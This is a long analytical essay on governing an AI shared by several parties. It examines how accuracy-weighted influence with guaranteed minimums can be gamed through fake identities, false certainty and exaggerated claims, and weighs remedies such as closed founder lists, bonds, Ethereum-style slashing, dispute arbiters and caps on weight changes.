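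AI agents that act for a firm raise the same difficulty. A credential can link several agents to the person who vouches for them, which would expose someone who ran six agents alone. But a firm could have a different employee vouch for each agent. Adler and colleagues expect that verifying agents and their principals will require a fuller framework.

Even among individuals, a credential proves only that a distinct person exists, and somebody else may control that person's account. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) studied this problem at Idena, a blockchain that aimed to give each verified person one vote and one reward. Every one to three weeks, all participants worldwide had to solve six picture puzzles at the same time, within two minutes. The researchers estimated that hardly anyone could keep up more than one account, and nobody more than three. Idena also locked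 up a fifth of each account's earnings. A seller could still withdraw that money after selling the account, which cancelled its verified status, so buyers had little reason to trust a sale.

No bots passed the test between August 2019 and May 2022, the period studied, but organisers paid people to take it and hand over their account keys. By the end of the period, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. If Idena's accounts had equally shared a guaranteed 0.5 of an AI's weight, those entities would have held about 0.2. The rewards at stake were only $2 to $14 per round of tests. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, so the study partly describes his own project's failure.

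A closed list doesn't prevent such deals. A poor founder could accept money to report whatever a rich one tells it to, even though both are real, distinct and correctly named.

### Rules that ignore copies

If the parties can't find out who owns each account, they might look for a rule that gives the same result however many copies take part. Voting theorists have a similar idea, called independence of clones. Clones are candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. Under a rule that is independent of clones, adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the group wins, or whether any candidate outside it wins. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea with Oregon's 1934 election for governor. The Democrat won with 116,677 votes, although two Republicans, one running as an independent, had 182,442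 between them.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, apply this idea to training language models. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better and fit a scoring function to their choices. The standard method ranks each answer by how often it wins on average against the others in the set, so copies can change the ranking. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 80% of the time. A wins 65% on average and B wins 55%. If the set contains three near-identical versions of C instead of one, A's average falls to 62.5% and B's rises to 67.5%, even though people's preferences are the same. Procaccia and colleagues give an answer less weight when the set contains others like it, and prove that near-copies then make little difference to the scores.

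In both cases the copies are options, such as candidates or answers, and a fixed group of people judges them, whereas a party that splits creates copies of a judge. A shared AI that maximises a weighted sum already ignores copied options, because a second copy of a plan gets the same score as the original.

Copied judges are much harder to deal with. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) cite earlier work showing that if extra votes are free, any rule under which nobody gains by voting twice is unresponsive to what voters want. Such a rule can follow voters when they all agree, since extra votes don't make them any more unanimous, but otherwise it must leave most of the decision to chance. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) found a similar obstacle for rules that don't use chance. If voters may rank the options in any order, no such rule can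 treat all options alike and also give nobody a reason to vote twice or stay away. Wagman and Conitzer study rules for cases where each extra vote has a cost, and a bond for each identity would be one such cost.

The parties could also compare what the accounts report, and make those that report the same thing share one portion of the guaranteed weight. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, develop such rules for posts in a news feed. The simplest rule groups posts that have the same close neighbours, gives each group an equal portion of the visibility, and divides that portion equally within the group. They then average the results over many definitions of "close", so that no single cut-off decides the outcome. The total visibility of a set of near-copies has a limit that depends on how much they differ, but not on how many there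 are.

Grouping parties by the similarity of their reports would be a bad way to share out a floor. Suppose five parties set aside 0.5, four of them correctly report a 10% risk, and Bob falsely claims certainty. They form two groups with 0.25 each, so Bob gets 0.25 to himself while the four accurate parties get 0.0625 each. Good forecasters tend to agree because they are all close to the truth, so a guarantee based on similarity gives them less protection and rewards strange claims.

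It would also miss a party that bets on both sides through paired identities, because those identities disagree on purpose. In a news feed, an attacker who makes posts less alike also weakens the message the posts were meant to repeat, but Bob's paired accounts have no common message to weaken.

### Why reports can't reveal who copied whom

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no test of the reports alone can always distinguish copying from independent agreement. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, each source is right 70% of the time, and two reports both say that it is true. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability that the claim is true is still 0.7. If the sources are independent, the probability is

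0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845

Anyone who sees only the two reports must give the same answer in both cases, and will be wrong by at least 0.072 in one of them. So no rule based only on the reports can both ignore every copy and give independent agreement its proper weight.

Bara also tested a defence that groups reports by similar wording, which may be a clue that they share a source. A small language model estimated a fictional company's revenue, and each set of four reports was based on either one shared memo or four independent ones. Bara varied the wording of the explanations separately. Changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.425, while going from one memo to four changed it by 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At every similarity cut-off, the method either wrongly merged or wrongly split at least 84.6% of the relevant pairs. Bara designed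 the wording to be misleading and used a single model, so ordinary reports might be easier to sort.

Records of where each report came from would help, but participants who benefit from looking independent can hide or falsify them, as Bara points out. Even accurate records wouldn't be enough to decide who deserves a minimum. Two rival states that rely on the same satellite images should each have one, while a company that runs six teams with separate data should have only one in total.

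### One minimum for each group

The guarantee therefore has to follow ownership. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025) shows that checking a rule account by account can be misleading. In the market it studies, no single account can gain much by lying once there are enough accounts. The same is true of owners only if every owner's share of the accounts shrinks towards zero. An owner that keeps a fixed share can profit by having its accounts lie together. A shared AI with only five parties has too few owners for each one's share to become negligible.

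A group floor compares the combined weight of related accounts with a single minimum. Suppose Bob's two accounts, each with a weight of 0.05, bet on opposite sides of a coin toss. After the update, one has 0.10 and the other has nothing. If each account had its own clipped floor of 0.05, the top-up would bring Bob's total to 0.145. With a group floor of 0.1, his total is still at the minimum, so he gets no top-up. Since splitting gains nothing under the bare rule, a group floor leaves Bob in the same position as if he had one account. He still has the free option that any single party has under a clipped floor, unless the parties ring-fence the group's minimum instead.

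It can be hard to decide who belongs to which group. Suppose Alice's firm and Carol's firm compete with each other but each own half of a third firm. If a link to any member is enough to join a group, all three firms share one minimum of 0.1, even though two of them are competitors. If the joint venture counts as a separate party, Alice and Carol gain an extra minimum between them. The simplest rule from Berriaud and colleagues would give all three firms a full portion, because each has a different set of neighbours. State-owned companies and allies with a joint military command would raise similar questions.

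The parties also have a stake in which groups are judged to be linked. If five groups share 0.5 equally and an arbiter merges two of them, the other three rise from 0.1 to 0.125 each, while the merged two fall to 0.0625 each. Each group therefore gains by alleging links between others and hiding its own. An arbiter with no weight of its own would have less reason to take sides.

A group also needs a rule for dividing top-ups among its members. Suppose two members have 0.05 each, and one loses everything by falsely claiming certainty. If the group divides its restored weight equally, the reckless member gets 0.05 back and has the free option again. If it divides the weight according to what each member has left, the reckless member gets nothing and the other gets the full 0.1. The second rule discourages gambling if the members are separate, but makes no difference to an owner who controls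 both.

### Would a more elaborate procedure work?

*On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (Pan, Mazorra and colleagues, 2024) extends the revelation principle, a standard theorem of mechanism design, to people who can use several identities. The result leaves the parties much less reason to hope that a cleverer procedure, perhaps with several rounds of bids and reports, would protect small parties without checking identities.

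Suppose a procedure treats all identities alike, and each participant has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, possibly one that uses extra identities. Pan and colleagues show that the outcome of everyone following these strategies could also come from a simpler rule that asks each participant for their private information, and under which no one would gain by lying or adding an identity. So if no such rule can produce an outcome, no procedure of this kind can, however elaborate.

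Few outcomes pass this test. Pan and colleagues consider bidders for one unit of a good, each of whom privately knows what it is worth to them. The rule must treat bidders alike, hand out the whole unit, and charge nothing to anyone who bids zero. Under these conditions, only a second-price auction, where the highest bidder gets the whole unit and pays the second-highest bid, makes it best to bid honestly under a single identity.

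To see why, suppose a rule gives some of the good to low bidders even when there are many of them. A high bidder can add an identity that bids low and profit from part of their share. To prevent this, the high bidder's payoff against n low bids must be at least the payoff against n + 1 low bids plus that profit. The profit shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so the profits add up without limit, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... does. The high bidder would therefore need an infinite payoff, which is impossible, so the low bidders' share must shrink to nothing as their number grows. Further steps extend this result to any number of bidders.

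If the good is weight in a shared AI, this outcome is the opposite of a floor. The theorem assumes that parties can pay for weight and value every unit of it equally, so it doesn't cover every agreement. But Alice's split into nine identities led to a similar result without payments.

The proof also has some exceptions. One rule divides the good in proportion to the bids but halves the total for each identity, so adding an identity never benefits a bidder. With five parties, it would hand out only about 3% of the weight. Pan and colleagues also consider a weaker standard, which requires extra identities to be unprofitable only on average, assuming everyone else is honest and uses one identity. This permits a lottery among high bidders at a price that rises with the number of bids, but low bidders still have no guaranteed share. More rules are possible when there are several identical items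 and each bidder wants only one, but parties to a shared AI usually want as much weight as they can get.

A closed list avoids the theorem by giving up equal treatment, since a named founder gets a guaranteed minimum and a stranger with the same record and bid does not.

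## Can bonds and forfeits make reckless claims costly?

Once the agreement names the founders, it can also require each of them to post a bond, something of value that the founder loses if its claim proves wrong. A party at a clipped floor would then have something to lose by claiming certainty. The bond deters a false claim only if its expected loss outweighs the influence the party hopes to win.

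### How large must the bond be?

Suppose Bob is at the floor e and falsely claims certainty about an event that everyone knows has probability p. Without a bond, this gains him e(1 − e)p(1 − p) ÷ (e + (1 − e)p) of weight on average, as before. He forfeits a bond F only if the event doesn't happen, so he expects to lose (1 − p)F. The gain and the loss are equal when

F = e(1 − e)p ÷ (e + (1 − e)p)

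measured in units of weight. With a floor of 0.1, this is 0.047 for an event with a 10% chance and 0.082 for a coin toss. It approaches e(1 − e), or 0.09, as the event becomes nearly certain. Likely events need larger bonds because Bob seldom has to forfeit them. The agreement can't know p in advance, so it would have to ask for the full 0.09. That is also enough for a party above its floor, since a party with weight w needs a bond of at most e − w², which is 0.06 at a weight of 0.2.

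A bond posted in influence deters false certainty only by cancelling most of the guarantee. If Bob stakes his weight as the bond, a failed claim leaves him with 0.01, nine tenths less than the floor guaranteed. A party that was sincerely certain but wrong would lose just as much.

A bond paid in money doesn't reduce a party's guaranteed minimum influence, but setting its size requires putting a price on control. Suppose Bob would pay $1 billion for full control of the AI for as long as a win would last, and values smaller shares in proportion. The bond is then $90 million. This may be too little if a tipping point is near. Suppose the next decision alone is worth $1 billion to Bob and he needs more than half the weight to win it. If he claims that an event with an 11% chance is certain, he gains an 11% chance of winning the decision, worth $110 million on average, and expects to forfeit only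 0.89 × $90 million = $80 million. Deterring him would take a bond of about $124 million. The other parties can't see what the decision is worth to him, and he has an incentive to understate it.

### Flat forfeits and graduated charges

Under the simplest forfeit, a party loses its bond when a claim it called certain turns out to be false. Bob can avoid this by saying 90% instead, which gives him most of the same gain. If the agreement extends the forfeit to every failed claim above 50%, he can say 50%, but a party that honestly reports 60% loses its whole bond four times in ten.

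A charge based on a proper scoring rule, such as a fixed maximum multiplied by the quadratic loss, rises gradually with the size of the error. Another option is to charge Bob for exactly the weight the floor adds at each top-up. The table gives Bob's expected gain over an honest report under these charges, with money converted to its worth in weight. It assumes that the event has a 10% chance, Bob is at a floor of 0.1, and Alice reports 10%.

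| Bob's stated probability | No charge | Flat forfeit of 0.09 for failed certainty | Quadratic charge of up to 0.09 | Charge for each top-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.008 | +0.008 | +0.007 | −0.001 |
| 50% | +0.026 | +0.026 | +0.011 | −0.012 |
| 90% | +0.040 | +0.040 | −0.018 | −0.039 |
| 100% | +0.043 | −0.038 | −0.030 | −0.047 |

The quadratic charge makes the boldest lies unprofitable, but Bob still does best by reporting about 40%. Near the truth, his gain from the floor grows in proportion to the exaggeration, while the extra charge grows only with its square, so a small enough lie always benefits him. Raising the maximum charge to 0.9 of full control brings his best lie to within about five percentage points of the truth. Bringing it to within one point requires a maximum charge of 4.5 times full control, or $4.5 billion at Bob's price. Honest parties are charged too, because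 even a well-judged estimate of 10% sometimes looks bad afterwards, but the agreement could refund everyone the same amount whatever they report.

Charging Bob for top-ups works better, because his weight and money together are then worth what the bare rule would have given him. Under that rule, he does best by reporting honestly when the others report what he believes. But he also pays when he is sincerely wrong. In the shipment example, he would pay for 0.047 of weight after every punctual shipment, or $47 million at his own price. The floor becomes a right to buy influence at a fixed price, so a founder who ran out of money would lose the floor's protection.

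### Can delayed rewards expose a lucky party?

Another way to discourage recklessness is to make a party build a long record before it is rewarded. Foster and Young (2007) show in *The Hedge Fund Game* why this works badly for fund managers.

Suppose a manager with no skill holds $100 million in safe bonds and wants to appear to beat them by 10% a year. The manager collects $10 million by selling options that pay their buyers a total of $110 million if a share index falls below some level, chosen so that the chance of this is about 9%. If the index stays above that level, the fund has $110 million and the manager reports an excess return of 10%. If it falls below, the fund pays the buyers everything it has. On average the fund earns no more than the bonds would have, but in most years the manager appears skilled.

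The chance of repeating this for ten years without a crash is 1 ÷ 1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%. Under the usual fee of 2% of the fund and 20% of excess returns, the unskilled manager can expect to earn more than $40 million over the decade, roughly half of what a skilled manager would earn.

Suppose investors pay the 20% bonus only at the end. If the fund survives, it has grown to $352 million and the bonus is $43.3 million. Foster and Young's working paper gives this figure as the expected bonus, but the expected bonus is about $16.7 million once the risk of a crash is included. That is still a large reward for no skill, and the manager also collects the 2% fees along the way. High-water marks don't help, because the fund grows every year until it collapses. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) reports that unskilled managers can still capture a substantial part of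 the fees when contracts include clawbacks or outright penalties.

Penalties have a different problem because a penalty that deters risk-neutral imitators also deters the skilled managers they imitate. Suppose each manager must put $10 million in escrow and loses it if the fund crashes. An unskilled imitator has a 61.4% chance of losing it, an expected loss of $6.1 million, and a 38.6% chance of collecting the fee. The job is worth taking if the fee is above $15.9 million. A skilled manager never loses the escrow, but could have invested that $10 million at the same excess return and made $15.9 million. The skilled manager therefore also needs a fee above $15.9 million, and the two thresholds are equal for any size of escrow.

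A party to a shared AI can imitate skill in much the same way, by calling unlikely events impossible. Suppose each round includes one event with a 10% chance of happening, and Bob reports 0% while the others report 10%. He has a 35% chance of a perfect record after ten rounds. If he gets one, his weight will have risen from 0.1 to 0.24, even though he knew nothing the others didn't. Nobody could tell from the record alone whether he was skilled or lucky.

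Foster and Young's result on penalties carries over only in part, because it depends on the skilled manager having a better use for the escrowed money. A state that forecasts shipments well gives up no more than any other state by leaving $90 million in government bonds, so a money bond can deter reckless parties without deterring accurate ones. A bond paid in weight can also deter accurate parties, because they could have used that weight to win more.

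Making a party return its top-ups out of later gains, a kind of clawback, could even encourage wilder claims. After five failures Bob would owe 0.5. A correct claim about a 10% event would raise his weight by 0.426, and he would have to give all of it back. A correct claim about a 1% event would raise it by 0.817, which is more than he owes, so he would turn to less likely events. Foster and Young conclude that skilled managers have to reveal more about their strategies and risks. Parties to a shared AI could similarly ask for the evidence behind an extreme claim instead of waiting to see how it turns out.

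### A party can't lose more than it has

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses people and firms that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident with a $100,000 liability exactly like one with a $30,000 liability. In Shavell's model of strict liability, where injurers must pay whether or not they were careless, people with very few assets take no care. Above that level, people with more assets take more care.

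Suppose the agreement asks for a bond of $90 million and Bob has only $30 million. If the others accept his $30 million, he still gains on average by falsely claiming to be certain of any event with more than about a 5% chance. If they insist on the full bond, he can't make strong claims at all.

There is some historical evidence that people act more carefully when they stand to lose more. In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880. New marital property laws limited the liability of bankers who married after the laws passed, but not of those who had married before. Banks run by the protected bankers borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers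 whose liability had fallen most, which makes it less likely that other differences between the bankers explain the results.

*Shareholder liability and bank failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared around 4,200 state-regulated banks in neighbouring US states during the Great Depression. In most states, shareholders of a failed bank could be required to pay up to the face value of their shares on top of losing them. In the others, they lost only the shares, and banks there were 29% more likely to get into distress. The extra payment fell due only after a bank had failed, so it couldn't have kept the bank solvent directly. The difference probably came from how people behaved before the failure, although some of it may have come from depositors who trusted one kind of bank more.

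In a summary of the study, Aldunate (2021) suggests that extended liability worked mainly because managers and directors held large amounts of their banks' shares, and notes that ownership is more dispersed today. Those bankers stood to lose their own money, but when a state posts a bond, taxpayers bear the loss and the officials who made the claim may not. A bond of $90 million might therefore restrain a minister less than it would restrain a company's owner.

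### Do bonds favour the rich?

A fixed bond matters much less to a rich party than to a poor one. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring every operator to have $2 million in assets would exclude some who could easily cover the expected losses. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) again finds that such requirements can improve care but may keep out parties with few assets.

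One reply is to scale the bond to each party's means. The bond only has to exceed what the party expects to gain, as the party itself values it. If a poor state would pay at most $100 million for full control, a bond of $9 million is enough to deter it. But a rich founder could then pay the poor state to make a false claim and cover the forfeit. For a similar problem, Shavell proposes extending liability to others who control the injurer's actions, as when courts make a parent company pay for its subsidiary. The agreement could likewise make a backer liable, provided the other parties found out about the payment.

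Parties could also insure their bonds. A party whose claims fail 1% of the time would pay about $0.9 million per claim to insure a $90 million bond, plus the insurer's costs. An insurer that can judge how carefully a party forecasts will charge reckless parties more, but one that can't will charge everybody the same. In Shavell's model, a fully insured party then takes no care. That would recreate the free option, with the insurer paying for it instead of Alice.

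### Honest warnings of rare disasters

A bond can make it expensive to warn of rare disasters, which the parties most need to hear about. Suppose Bob honestly puts the chance of a disaster at 5% while the others put it at 0.1%. If anyone who warns of a disaster that doesn't happen forfeits a fixed bond, Bob would lose his 95% of the time even if his estimate was exactly right.

A proper score is better for him in theory. If we ignore any effect on his weight, the quadratic charge with a maximum of $900 million costs him $2.25 million for an honest 5% forecast when no disaster comes, while copying the others costs $900. If the disaster does come, honesty saves him about $86 million. By his own estimate, he gains about $2.2 million on average by being honest. But he will almost certainly pay the $2.25 million, and the disaster might end the agreement or bankrupt him before he can benefit from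 the $86 million. If it would, he does better to copy the others.

A complacent party, like Foster and Young's unskilled manager, has the opposite advantage. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a party that always calls it impossible has about a 90% chance of going ten years without being proved wrong.

If the parties exempted warnings from forfeits, a protected party could keep blocking other people's plans with false alarms. Negligence law may offer a better answer. It makes people pay for harm only if they were careless. Shavell shows that this gives stronger incentives than strict liability, because taking proper care removes the liability instead of only making an accident less likely. People therefore take proper care even when they own somewhat less than the harm they might cause.

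The agreement could similarly let Bob keep his bond after a false alarm if he had followed an agreed standard of evidence. This would protect honest warnings and could work with a smaller bond. But somebody would have to judge the evidence, which is harder than checking whether a disaster happened. For some risks, the parties could instead score predictions about early signs, such as whether inspectors will find cracks in a reactor. Such predictions come true often enough to reward a party for being right.

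### Ethereum's slashing

The blockchain Ethereum already takes forfeits on a large scale without a human judge. Its operators, called validators, deposit its currency, ether (ETH), and vote on which transactions to record. If a validator signs two contradictory messages, the network takes part of its deposit and expels it, a penalty called slashing. Anyone can verify the offence by comparing the two signed messages.

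According to Ethereum's own guide, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a validator with 32 ETH immediately loses 0.0078125 ETH, about a four-thousandth of its deposit, and begins a removal period of 36 days. On day 18 it pays a second penalty, which grows if the network has slashed many others at about the same time. eth2book's *Slashing* gives the formula:

correlation penalty = the smaller of B and 3SB ÷ T

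where B is the validator's balance, S is the total balance of the validators slashed around the same time, and T is all the ether at stake. If the offenders hold 1% of the total, a validator with 32 ETH loses 0.96 ETH. If they hold 10%, it loses 9.6 ETH, and if they hold a third, it loses everything. An isolated mistake is cheap, while a coordinated attack could cost the attackers their whole deposits.

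Nearly all Ethereum slashings so far seem to have been accidental. According to eth2book, all but one of those it covers apparently happened because an operator ran the same validator on two machines, perhaps to make it more reliable. The initial penalty used to be much larger, up to 1 ETH. In a note on slashing, mikeneuder warns that unnecessarily high risks could deter operators from useful steps such as merging their validators. The small number of deliberate offences could mean that the threat works or that few people wanted to attack.

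Slashing punishes validators for signing contradictory messages, which an honest validator never has to do. Forecasting is a much harder case because an honest forecaster who says 90% is still wrong one time in ten. The closest equivalent would be to punish a party that gave the AI two different probabilities for the same event. That would stop a party from betting on both sides through two identities if the others knew that both belonged to it, but it would not catch a single false claim, which contradicts nothing else the party has signed.

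The correlation penalty may be more useful. Parties at their floors could agree to make the same false claim, and a forfeit that grew with the number of failures would make this expensive. But honest parties often rely on the same evidence and go wrong together. Their penalty would then be largest after a surprise that nobody could have foreseen, although the prospect of it would also encourage them to look for independent evidence. Ethereum's developers have considered a similar trade-off for validators that go offline. *EIP-7716* (dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposes raising the penalty only when more stake is offline than the recent average. An agreement could likewise raise the forfeit only when there are more shared mistakes than usual.

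### Who decides that a claim was wrong?

Most forecasts need somebody to establish what happened. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, leaves disputed cases to a system called UMA. Someone proposes a result and posts a bond. If nobody objects in time, the result stands. If someone objects and the dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote on the result. Those with more tokens get more votes, and UMA fines those who vote with the minority.

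In March 2025, Polymarket users had bet $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reports that the market's probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two sides had announced no agreement, and the market then paid out on "yes". The required bond was $750, about a ten-thousandth of the money at stake. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that one large holder of UMA tokens swung the vote on the outcome. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against users' expectations but refused refunds. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA later said that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation.

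In *UMIP-189*, Poettcker (2025) proposed a new contract for Polymarket, which UMA token holders approved on 6 August. Only whitelisted accounts could now propose results, though anyone could still dispute them (The Block, *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*). To qualify, an account needed at least five proposals in the previous six months and an accuracy of at least 95%. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, and that the whitelist grew from 37 accounts to 177 by November.

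Proposals therefore improved once proposers needed a track record as well as a bond, though this compares only one month with another. The change also gave more power to a gatekeeper. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* says that Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, manages the list at its own discretion. The change did not address the vote, which is what went wrong in March.

Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, found that the ten largest accounts cast more than half the votes in most disputes. At least one voter had bet on the result in over 300 disputes in the previous year, nearly one in five. Polymarket had more than 1,150 disputed bets in 2026 by then, more than in all of 2025, although it was also growing fast and said that only 0.2% of its contracts led to a vote. One voter who bet on the disputes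 he judged defended the practice, arguing that people with nothing at stake spend "five minutes max" on a case, while a bettor has a reason to study it.

The fine for voting with the minority is a forfeit that can punish accurate votes, because it depends on how others voted rather than on the facts. A small voter who thinks the largest accounts are mistaken can expect to be fined for voting against them. The fine encourages accuracy when voters expect the majority to be right, but when they expect a few large holders to decide the result, it encourages them to vote the way they think those holders will.

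Some disputes have no clear answer even for an honest judge. In June 2026, $345 million was tied up in a bet on peace with Iran because traders disputed whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). The Defiant (2026) describes an $85 million dispute over a company's bitcoin sale. Another contract went to final review in December after traders challenged two proposed results (EconoTimes, *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*).

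The parties to a shared AI would need a rule for bonds on claims that prove unclear. If they always return the bond, Bob can protect himself by making vague claims, but if they take it, his rivals can cost him money just by starting a dispute. They could limit bonds to claims with an agreed test and a named source of data, such as whether a shipment arrived by noon. A claim without such a test shouldn't change anyone's weight either, since updating the weights also requires knowing what happened. But Bob can still use an untestable claim to influence what the AI does, and a bond can't deter that.

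The parties would be poor judges of one another's claims. Suppose five founders share an AI, and the other four each get $22.5 million of Bob's $90 million bond if they rule against him. They could remove this motive by destroying the money, as Ethereum does with the ether it takes as a penalty, but the ruling would still affect their influence. If Bob has 0.1 of the influence and has claimed that an event with a 10% chance is certain, the others keep a combined 0.9 if they rule that it didn't happen, but only 0.474 if they admit that it did. They would need an arbiter who has no influence over the AI and whose fee doesn't depend on the verdict.

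## Can limits on how far one claim moves the weights help?

Bonds require a price and someone to act as judge. The parties could instead adopt an exposure cap, which limits the effect of any one claim and takes only arithmetic to apply. It can limit how fast a weight grows, how extreme a reported probability may be, how much of its weight a party stakes, or how much harm a party may claim.

### Capping growth

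A cap could limit each party's weight to a fixed multiple of its current value in one round, with any excess staying with the others. Without a cap, Bob at a clipped floor of 0.1 does best to claim certainty about an event with a 24% chance, which gains him 0.052 on average. If his weight can grow to at most 1.5 times its current value, a correct claim can't take him above 0.15, so a long shot is no longer his best choice. He does better to claim certainty about an event with a 63% chance, which is just unlikely enough for a correct claim to take him to the limit, and he still gains 0.031 on average.

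| Growth cap | Bob's best event | Expected gain from false certainty | Sure gain from two identities at the floor | Correct claims needed to go from 0.1 to a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.052 | 0.080 | 1 |
| 1.5 times | 63% | 0.031 | 0.042 | 4 |
| 1.1 times | 90% | 0.009 | 0.009 | 17 |

The fourth column shows what Bob gains if two identities take opposite sides of a coin toss. Under a cap of 1.5, their best reports are 75% and 25%, because the cap would remove any extra weight gained from more extreme reports.

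A patient party can get around the cap. Suppose Bob wants a weight of 0.28. Without a cap, he needs one correct claim about a 28% event, which takes three or four attempts on average. With a cap of 1.1, he can claim certainty about a new 90% event every round. Twelve successes in a row, which also have a 28% chance, take him to 0.28. Each failure returns him to 0.1, so he needs about 25 rounds on average, roughly seven times as many as without the cap.

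A cap also gives well-informed parties a reason to hide what they know, because it limits their gains but not their losses. Suppose Bob has a weight of 0.3 and thinks an event is 80% likely, while Alice reports 40%. Under a cap of 1.1, an honest report gives Bob a weight of 0.33 if the event happens and 0.125 if it doesn't. By his own estimate, that averages 0.289, which is less than he started with. He does better to report 46%, which still gives him 0.33 if the event happens but leaves him with 0.278 if it doesn't.

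### Trimming extreme probabilities

The AI could also treat every report above 99% as 99% and every report below 1% as 1%. This hardly affects the free option, because Bob's expected gain from false certainty about an event with a 10% chance only falls from 0.0426 to 0.0424. Even if the AI limited all reports to between 25% and 75%, he could still gain 0.038 by choosing the right event.

Trimming also hides differences between small risks. Suppose a plan would bring Alice a gain of 5, and she correctly puts the chance that it also causes her a loss of 1,000 at 0.1%. On average the plan is worth 4 to her. If trimming raises her reported chance to 1%, the AI expects her to lose 5 and drops the plan. The parties could avoid this by using the trimmed figures only to update the weights and using the original figures to choose plans.

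Trimming is more useful with a ring-fenced floor, where a failed claim of certainty would otherwise wipe out a party's contested share for good. If the AI counts Bob's certainty about a coin toss as 99%, being wrong divides his odds against Alice by 50 instead of reducing them to zero. He can win back the lost share, so he still has a reason to forecast carefully.

### Staking part of a weight

WSU lets a weight grow or shrink by at most a fraction η per round. Freeman and colleagues added this limit because an expert who staked all its weight could lose nearly all its influence in one bad round and then take a long time to recover. Since the limit applies equally to gains and losses, it gives Bob no reason to hide what he knows.

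Partial stakes don't remove the free option by themselves. If each party stakes half its weight under the bare rule, Bob's best expected gain at a clipped floor falls from 0.052 to 0.026, but it never becomes a loss, because the floor still covers whatever he loses of his stake.

Letting parties stake only what they hold above the floor removes the moral hazard, but this is the same as ring-fencing the floor, so a party exactly at its minimum can never rise. The parties could fix this by applying fixed share to the weight that isn't ring-fenced. Suppose Alice and Bob each have 0.1 ring-fenced, and every round the AI divides 2% of the remaining 0.8 equally between them. Bob then starts every round with at least 0.108. He can lose or multiply the extra 0.008, and his incentive to report honestly is the same as under the bare rule.

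Smaller stakes make the group learn more slowly. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 traders who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount on an event that happened half the time. After 150 rounds the market's forecast was still fluctuating, much as if it discounted old results by 4% a round. With full stakes, it tracked the observed frequency closely. Smaller stakes also kept money more evenly spread among the traders. Freeman and colleagues note a similar drawback in theory. For quadratic loss, a version of Hedge that averages the forecasts of K experts has regret of order ln K however many rounds there are, while the upper bound on WSU's regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

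### Limiting the harm a party can claim

None of these caps restrains a party that exaggerates how much it would suffer. In the blocked-plan example, Bob had a weight of 0.1 and could stop a plan worth 5 to Alice by claiming that he was certain to lose more than 45 from it. If the agreement limits claimed losses to 40, he can't stop the plan by exaggerating, but he also can't stop it if he really is certain to lose 100.

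Limiting how far one claim moves the weights reduces the effect of exaggeration but doesn't make members honest. In *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) study groups whose members privately know how much each option is worth to them, on a scale from 0 to 1, and can't pay each other. If the group picks the option with the highest weighted sum of reported values, a member with at most half the weight gains on average by reporting 1 for their best option and 0 for their worst, whatever their true values. So if Bob's best plan is worth 0.6 to him and his worst 0.5, he still does better on average by reporting 1 and 0. They prove that the only Pareto-efficient rules under which honesty is an equilibrium are those that always give the same member their favourite option. The result holds for any number of members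 and options, even if members' preferences are correlated.

This could make a floor worthless in some decisions. A party with most of the weight never loses by exaggerating too. Suppose Alice has 0.9 of the weight, Bob has 0.1, and they disagree about which of two plans is better. Each reports 1 for the plan they prefer and 0 for the other, and Alice always wins. The guarantee helps Bob only when the AI has some reliable measure of how much more is at stake for him.

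Rationing strong claims over many decisions is one way to get such a measure. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) proposes that each member's claims must match, over the whole series, how often each level of preference really occurs. If Bob faces a severe loss from about one plan in twenty, he gets five severe claims per hundred plans. A false alarm uses up a claim he may need later, so he does best to save his claims for the plans that matter most to him. The paper shows that the inefficiency caused by private information becomes negligible as the number of independent decisions grows. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects an error in the original paper's definition of approximate honesty, but confirms that the fraction of lies shrinks towards zero.

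The parties would have to agree in advance how often each faces severe losses, and each would want a high estimate for itself. Real dangers also tend to come together, so a state at war might run out of severe claims when it needed them most.

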